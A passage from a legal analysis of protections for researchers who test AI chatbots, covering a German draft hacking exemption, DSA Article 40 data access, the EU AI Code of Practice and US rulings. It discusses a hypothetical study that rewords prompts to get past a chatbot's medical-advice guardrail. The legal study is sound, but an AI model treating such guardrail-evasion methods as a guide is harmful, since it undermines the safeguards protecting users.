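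Belgium's ban on publishing without the centre's consent could then keep a medical risk secret for as long as the flaw lasts, even though patients could protect themselves if they knew about it. Portugal's ten-day period for deleting data might never start if the provider never fixes the flaw completely. If it did start, the team might have to destroy the saved answers just as the provider began to dispute its findings. A rule for AI could let researchers keep invented test conversations as evidence and require early deletion only of other people's data. It could also set a fixed date after which they may publish the risk, but let them withhold the exact prompts for longer.

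The German draft has no such deadlines and lets the researcher decide when to report a flaw and when to publish it. This suits slow studies, but it gives a provider no assurance that it will learn of a dangerous flaw before the public does. The draft does not make any reporting procedure compulsory, on the grounds that none is generally accepted. There is even less agreement on how to report flaws in AI models.

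### The chatbot study under the German draft

Most of the 20,000 prompts would not need the exemption. If a court took the less convincing view that a guardrail against medical advice is access security, the team would have to show that its reworded questions met the conditions of the draft's section 202a(3).

The team's intention to find a "security gap" would be open to dispute for the reasons already given, although a judge who treated the guardrail as access security could hardly deny that a way around it is a security gap. The team would also have to plan from the outset to report the gap to the provider or the BSI. A study meant only for a medical journal would fail this condition, however useful the article was. The team can easily avoid this by writing the planned report into its study protocol, with a date and the provider's reporting address, before it sends the first prompt. Kipker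 recommends keeping this kind of record.

Necessity is harder to show. A prosecutor could say that the first successful rewording established the flaw and that every later one was unnecessary. The team would reply that the flaw it is looking for is a rate, which nobody can measure with one question. That reply is good if the sample size has a statistical justification. If 2,000 reworded prompts would give a sufficiently precise result, the team should replace the other 18,000 with ordinary questions or not send them.

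The prosecutor could also point out that there was only one provider to ask. The team would then have to explain why a request would not have worked equally well. It could support its explanation with correspondence showing, for example, that it had waited six months for the provider to answer a request about an earlier study. A court might still expect the team to try a neutral route first, such as a request through the university that does not identify the account.

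The draft would make no difference to the website study, because reading public settings is already lawful, but it would help a follow-up server-side scan considerably. If the team tested for a database flaw by making the database pause, the exemption would protect it even if a deliberate pause counts as altering data, as some lawyers believe. The team would lose the exemption if it downloaded the customer table to prove the flaw, and section 303b would still apply if it knowingly risked taking a shop offline.

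The draft would not stop the provider from closing the chatbot team's account on the second day or from suing over the ban on automated queries. Such action by the provider is the main legal difficulty for people who test AI services through an account. The ministry did not claim to solve every legal difficulty that security researchers face.

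## Rules that limit what providers can forbid researchers

A criminal exemption like the one the German Justice Ministry drafted would leave an AI provider free to close a researcher's account or sue her for breaking its terms. Only a rule that binds the provider could prevent this, and the EU has one for the largest online services. In August 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under it.

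### Who can use Article 40(12)

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. It places extra duties on services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". Article 40 requires these services to give researchers access to data in two ways. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator vets the researchers and requires the service to give them internal data. Under Article 40(12), researchers deal directly with the service, which must give them access without undue delay to data that are "publicly accessible" in its online interface.

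The second way has lighter conditions. The article, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. Article 34 lists these risks, including illegal content, damage to elections, and serious harm to public health or to people's physical and mental well-being.

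*Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, confirms that researchers do not need a university post to use Article 40(12). But they cannot meet the condition on commercial interests just by declaring them. A company that sells AI security tests would therefore struggle to qualify, although the German draft exemption would have covered its staff.

The DSA does not define "publicly accessible". Daphne Keller's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the term should cover whatever a service displays to the public. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, temporarily hid all posts from visitors who had not logged in, though anyone could still open an account and see them. In Keller's view, a service should not be able to use such a trivial barrier to withhold data from researchers. She would protect users' privacy through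 the requirement that researchers take only the data they need, rather than through a narrow definition of public data.

### X's ban on scraping

The Commission treated the ban on scraping in X's terms as a breach of the DSA. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, €40 million of it for failures over researchers' access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the decision, which a committee of the US House of Representatives had published. The Commission wrote that a contractual ban on independent data collection is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12", and told X to change its terms.

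It also decided that researchers who meet the conditions can scrape without asking permission first, since waiting might itself cause undue delay. If X detects and blocks them, they have to show that they qualify before they can continue. This order would suit the chatbot team well, because the provider would not learn about the study until it tried to stop the team.

X's application procedure shows why a right that depends on the company's approval may be of little use to researchers. For the first five months, X had no defined process and approved nobody. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees assessed applications part-time. X rejected people who had no institutional affiliation or lived outside the EU, although Article 40(12) requires neither affiliation nor EU residence. It steered some of them towards a paid service that cost at least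 $5,000 a month.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to put this right. X promised free access, faster screening and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, and that the board of national regulators had found it insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit.

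Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X has agreed to stop prohibiting scraping by contract but has not agreed to stop blocking it technically. In the terms used for AI testing, X's commitment amounts to a legal safe harbour but not a technical one.

Bekavac and Palmieri also have evidence that official research interfaces are a poor substitute for independent collection. They ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the accounts received, and searched for the same posts through the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower requirement alone excluded 49.35% of the posts that its users had seen. AI researchers have the same worry about testing through an API.

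### Democracy Reporting International in the Berlin courts

A regulator's decision comes too late for a researcher who needs data next month, so Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit organisation in Berlin, took X to court. In DRI's first case, over the 2025 German election, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide data. The court lifted the order after a hearing, as heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports.

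DRI had waited too long to seek an interim order. German courts grant these orders only in urgent cases, and an applicant who does nothing for more than a month or two suggests that the matter can wait. DRI then set X strict deadlines, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), whose writers all work for DRI or for the civil rights group that supported its second case.

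On 5 November 2025 DRI applied to X for data on foreign manipulation and fake accounts before the Hungarian election of April 2026. X refused on 12 December, and DRI went to court five days later. The regional court, this time with a different judge, ruled that it had no jurisdiction over a company based in Ireland. On 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court, the Kammergericht, overturned that decision and ordered X to give DRI access through its API until 30 June, with no limit on volume.

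The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves. For jurisdiction, it treated the refusal of access as similar to a tort, which allows researchers to sue where they carry out the research. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues emphasise that this is a large practical gain, because few research projects could pay for a lawsuit in Ireland. The court also rejected X's arguments that an organisation cannot be a "researcher" and that DRI was an activist group. It considered the request proportionate because DRI wanted only public data for three months on either side of the election.

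The ruling does not bind other German courts, so they may disagree. The single judge who heard the appeal also decided a disputed question of EU law without referring it to the Court of Justice, because there was no time. X can still contest the matter in full proceedings.

Enforcement was a weaker point. DRI asked the court to threaten X with a fine of up to €250,000. The court refused because German procedure does not allow an advance threat when an order requires something that only the defendant can do. DRI could have applied afterwards for coercive payments, but the Code of Civil Procedure limits each one to €25,000. An AI team might be better placed if it only wanted its account left alone, because an order not to block someone is a prohibition, and German courts can threaten the higher amount for prohibitions.

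The chatbot team would face an argument about jurisdiction that DRI did not. DRI's claim did not rest on a contract, whereas the team has accepted terms that may require business users to litigate in San Francisco. The team's right would come from the DSA, so a German judge might well refuse to let standard terms move the claim there, but the Berlin ruling does not settle this.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are public data

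On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November, puts ChatGPT's monthly users in the EU at 159.1 million. ChatGPT is the only stand-alone chatbot on the list, though some other listed services include AI features, such as the AI summaries in Google Search. Claude's users have no rights under Article 40, however dangerous its answers might be, unless Anthropic's service also passes the user threshold and the Commission designates it.

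OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions. OpenAI did not contest this description, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules*.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission had not published the decision by early November. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the 159.1 million users are those of ChatGPT's search function, and that many conversations involve no search. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", which might include the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect Article 40(12) to give researchers a right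 to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but do not say whether this includes the chatbot's answers.

OpenAI could argue that a right to data does not include a right to make the service produce more data. A post on X exists before a researcher collects it, and thousands of people can read it, whereas ChatGPT writes an answer only after somebody has asked a question and shows it only to that person.

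The researchers probably have the stronger argument. Article 40(12) expressly applies to search engines, and a page of search results, like a ChatGPT answer, appears only when somebody types a query. If such pages did not count, the article would give researchers very little to study at a search engine. An answer that ChatGPT compiles from a web search does much the same job as a results page, but the comparison is weaker for an answer that comes from the model alone. ChatGPT runs searches automatically for some prompts and not others, so the team would collect both kinds of answer.

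The account requirement is a smaller obstacle. Anyone can register, and Keller's reasoning about X suggests that automatic registration does not make data private. It is harder to defend treating a paid subscription as a public interface. The team could use the free version instead, but the results would then apply only to people who do not pay.

Dangerous medical advice fits the article's purpose because public health is one of the listed risks. In the X decision, the Commission also interpreted "systemic risk" broadly, accepting small studies, exploratory studies and research that included comparisons with places outside the EU.

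A ban on automated collection keeps researchers from gathering what any user can see, whereas a ban on bypassing safeguards, for example by rewording a question after a refusal, concerns answers that the provider has tried to withhold from everybody. The team could reply that these answers are public in practice, because anyone who rephrases the question receives them. A court might accept this for a simple change of wording, but OpenAI would have a much stronger case for prompts that take expertise to write. Article 40(12) might therefore protect the larger and less contentious part of the study but leave the guardrail tests subject to the terms of service.

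### Records from inside the company

Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers ask for information that no outsider could collect, such as how often ChatGPT's filters block questions about medicines. With strict safeguards, this right might extend to a sample of real conversations, which could show how often real people receive dangerous advice. The team cannot learn this from its invented patients. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, raises the possibility that the right could also cover training data or model weights if researchers need them to identify a systemic risk.

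The process is slow and can hardly be kept from the provider. Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible for ChatGPT, has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide on an application. It then tells the company what data the researchers want. The company has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. OpenAI would almost certainly make the second objection to a request for model weights.

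Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, though some non-profit groups count as one. They must also publish their results free of charge. But they are not allowed to show the data to a journal's reviewers, which could make a disputed finding hard to defend.

This part of the law took full effect only in October 2025, so there is little experience with it. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of that year and that the applicants withdrew six. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention a more encouraging case, in which the research group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

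Both parts of Article 40 concern data, because the drafters had social media in mind, and neither obliges a provider to let someone attack its safeguards.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to what testers have asked for. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It describes how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, which include a duty to evaluate the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", and to try to make them misbehave.

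Under the code's safety and security chapter, providers bring in qualified outside evaluators before releasing such a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider searched early and found nobody suitable.

A provider commits that, after releasing a model, it will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to the model's written reasoning where that exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also commits not to train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

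The provider also gives these evaluators a legal and technical safe harbour by undertaking not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must follow the provider's disclosure procedure, but the provider can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. That is much shorter than the 90 days common in security research, and it avoids the open-ended secrecy that Belgian law allows.

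The main weakness is that each provider publishes its own criteria for selecting evaluators and decides who meets them. Its promise not to retaliate covers only the evaluators it has admitted, so someone who tests the public product from an ordinary account cannot rely on it. The old objection to access programmes, that providers choose their own evaluators, therefore still applies, although published criteria make it harder to exclude a critic without giving a reason.

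The code's second weakness is its scope. Every signatory has to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Providers should also look for other serious risks, including risks to public health, but wrong doses are unlikely to pose a risk serious enough for the code to cover. The code also gives access to models, but the chatbot team wants to test a consumer product.

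About two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the one that matters to testers. Meta refused to sign.

Signing the code is voluntary. A provider that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that does not sign has to convince the Commission by other means. If a signatory closed a researcher's account, she could not simply sue under the code. The act also gives her no formal right to complain about a breach of the rules on these models, although it gives that right to companies that build products on them. She could write to the Commission's AI Office, but it might not take up her case.

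Since 2 August 2026, by contrast, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models where other information is insufficient or where it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. Providers cannot use their terms of service to block an evaluation, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission decides what the experts study, and confidentiality rules restrict what they can publish. The chatbot team could give the Commission a reason to investigate, but it would not gain any of the Commission's powers.

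### American rulings on logins and terms

American law could apply directly to the chatbot team if the business addendum to OpenAI's European terms covers a university. American law protects testers mainly by distinguishing breach of contract from hacking, and it does little to limit the terms a company can set.

In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the law covers entering parts of a computer that are closed to the user, not misusing parts that are open. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written rule can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

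The dispute between hiQ and LinkedIn shows that winning on hacking law may not protect a scraper from a claim for breach of contract. LinkedIn told hiQ, an analytics company, to stop scraping public profiles and blocked it. In 2022 a federal appeals court decided, for the second time, that scraping a website open to everyone probably does not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors create false accounts. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

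The same judge, Edward Chen, ruled on Meta v. Bright Data in January 2024. Bright Data sells data it collects from websites, including Facebook and Instagram. It had accounts with both, so Meta argued that their terms bound it at all times. Chen read the terms as applying to people who use the services through their accounts, and found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the case a month later.

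Maass and colleagues took a similar position for PrivacyScore under German law, arguing that a person who never logs in has not agreed to anything. This helps the website study and perhaps a test of a chatbot that needs no account. The position has weaker support in America, however, because Chen was interpreting the wording of Meta's terms. To bind visitors without accounts, an AI provider could write broader terms and display them next to the input box.

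A third California case comes closer to protecting researchers as such. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for reports on hate speech, and demanded millions of dollars to compensate for the advertisers it had lost. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case under a state law against using lawsuits to silence public debate. He considered it obvious that X wanted to punish the group for its reports, and held that X could not use a claim for breach of contract to recover losses caused by what the group had said. X appealed.

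On that reasoning, an AI provider could not recover the income it lost when patients read the study and cancelled their subscriptions. A German court would probably reach the same result by considering the purpose of the ban on automated queries. Neither approach would prevent the provider from closing the researcher's account.

### Prosecutors and the Copyright Office

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It also generally ruled out charges based only on a breach of a website's terms. The department can change this policy at any time, and defendants cannot rely on it in court. Companies can still sue under the same act, and states have their own hacking laws.

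The policy protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability". As with the European exemptions, that wording may leave out tests for bias or bad advice. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. According to Johnson, HackerOne then wrote its own AI pledge because it thought industry action was important while there was no further guidance.

Researchers also sought protection through copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption for testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. Klyman and colleagues note that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator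 Mark Warner supported the request.

The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice in October 2024. The office found that the applicants had not shown that section 1201 was hindering their research, though it did not regard the research as unimportant. The obstacles they described, such as closed accounts, usage limits and terms of service, came from the providers' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not have removed them. The office also doubted that much of the testing, including prompts that get around a guardrail, involved bypassing a technical measure in the statute's sense.

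The researchers lost, but the US Copyright Office's reasoning is useful to them. A provider that threatened a tester under section 1201 would now have to explain why the office was wrong. The decision also supports the view that a guardrail differs from a lock on stored data, although a German court would not have to defer to the office.

An existing exemption for ordinary security research covers devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired, but it covers other people's computers only if their owner or operator has agreed. A chatbot on the provider's servers falls into the second group, so the researcher still needs the provider's consent. The right to study a program under German copyright law has a similar limit, because it depends on having a copy of the program, which users of a hosted chatbot don't have.

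The next round has begun. Petitions were due by 24 August 2026, and comments on renewing existing exemptions by 28 September. The current exemptions run until October 2027, so a new decision should come by then.

### State and federal AI bills

New American laws on AI have not created a safe harbour for researchers. In August 2026 the advocacy group disclose.io reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None of the ten bills makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbour.

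The review mainly covers people who use AI models to test other systems, not people who test the models themselves. But it also finds that "good faith" in the bills refers only to statements by developers or reports by whistleblowing employees, never to independent testing.

disclose.io worries that the laws could make testing harder. A developer that has to document how it prevents cyberattacks has a reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and no reason to ask whether the user has permission. The group admits that this is an inference, and that the companies refused such requests before the laws existed. The thresholds are also very high. In the California law, for example, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

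Connecticut's law has the most useful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access that damages data or a system and either lacks or exceeds authorisation. A test the owner has approved is therefore not an attack, but the definition does not protect independent probing, which by definition the provider has not approved.

Some bills rely on appointed inspectors. One New York bill would require developers to hire outside verifiers with access to unredacted documents, and the state would accredit these verifiers from 2029. A Massachusetts bill would require an independent evaluation of each catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Such inspections may well find things that uninvited researchers would miss, but they do not help a researcher who finds a problem without having been asked to look.

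At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. It contains nothing on security research, and no committee had scheduled a hearing by late August. An older proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, includes a safe harbour for research on social media. Klyman and colleagues think it probably excludes AI services, and in 2024 they asked Congress to add them. They also reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government forced them to.

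### How far each rule overrides a provider's terms

Article 40(12) of the DSA comes closest to overriding an AI provider's terms. It is the only one of these rules under which an authority has told a company to delete a ban from its contract and researchers have won a court order against a company that refused them. Researchers can rely on it before the provider has agreed to anything. The fine for a serious breach of the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, a stronger incentive to comply than the few hundred euros a researcher might claim for a closed account.

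The article applies to only one stand-alone chatbot. It excludes commercial testers, however carefully they work, and requires hobbyists to show that their projects concern a systemic risk in the EU. The right covers public data, so it probably does not extend to bypassing guardrails. It is almost irrelevant to the website study, since hardly any of the 20,000 sites are designated services and the team has accepted no terms that would need to be overridden.

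The Code of Practice protects riskier tests and is the only one of these instruments that expressly rules out technical retaliation. A team testing whether a model helps people make weapons would be better protected under the code than under the DSA, provided a signatory selected it. The medical study fits the DSA better, because its risks are too ordinary for the code but it concerns public health, uses a product open to everyone and needs no special access.

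If the team chose ChatGPT and began after January 2027, it could reasonably argue that OpenAI could not use the ban on automated queries to stop the ordinary questions. It should write down in advance how it meets each condition of Article 40(12), so that it can respond within days if OpenAI blocks the account. It would also have to go to court quickly, as DRI learned. The team would still need OpenAI's permission to ask the reworded questions, or a contract clause that a judge would read in the team's favour.
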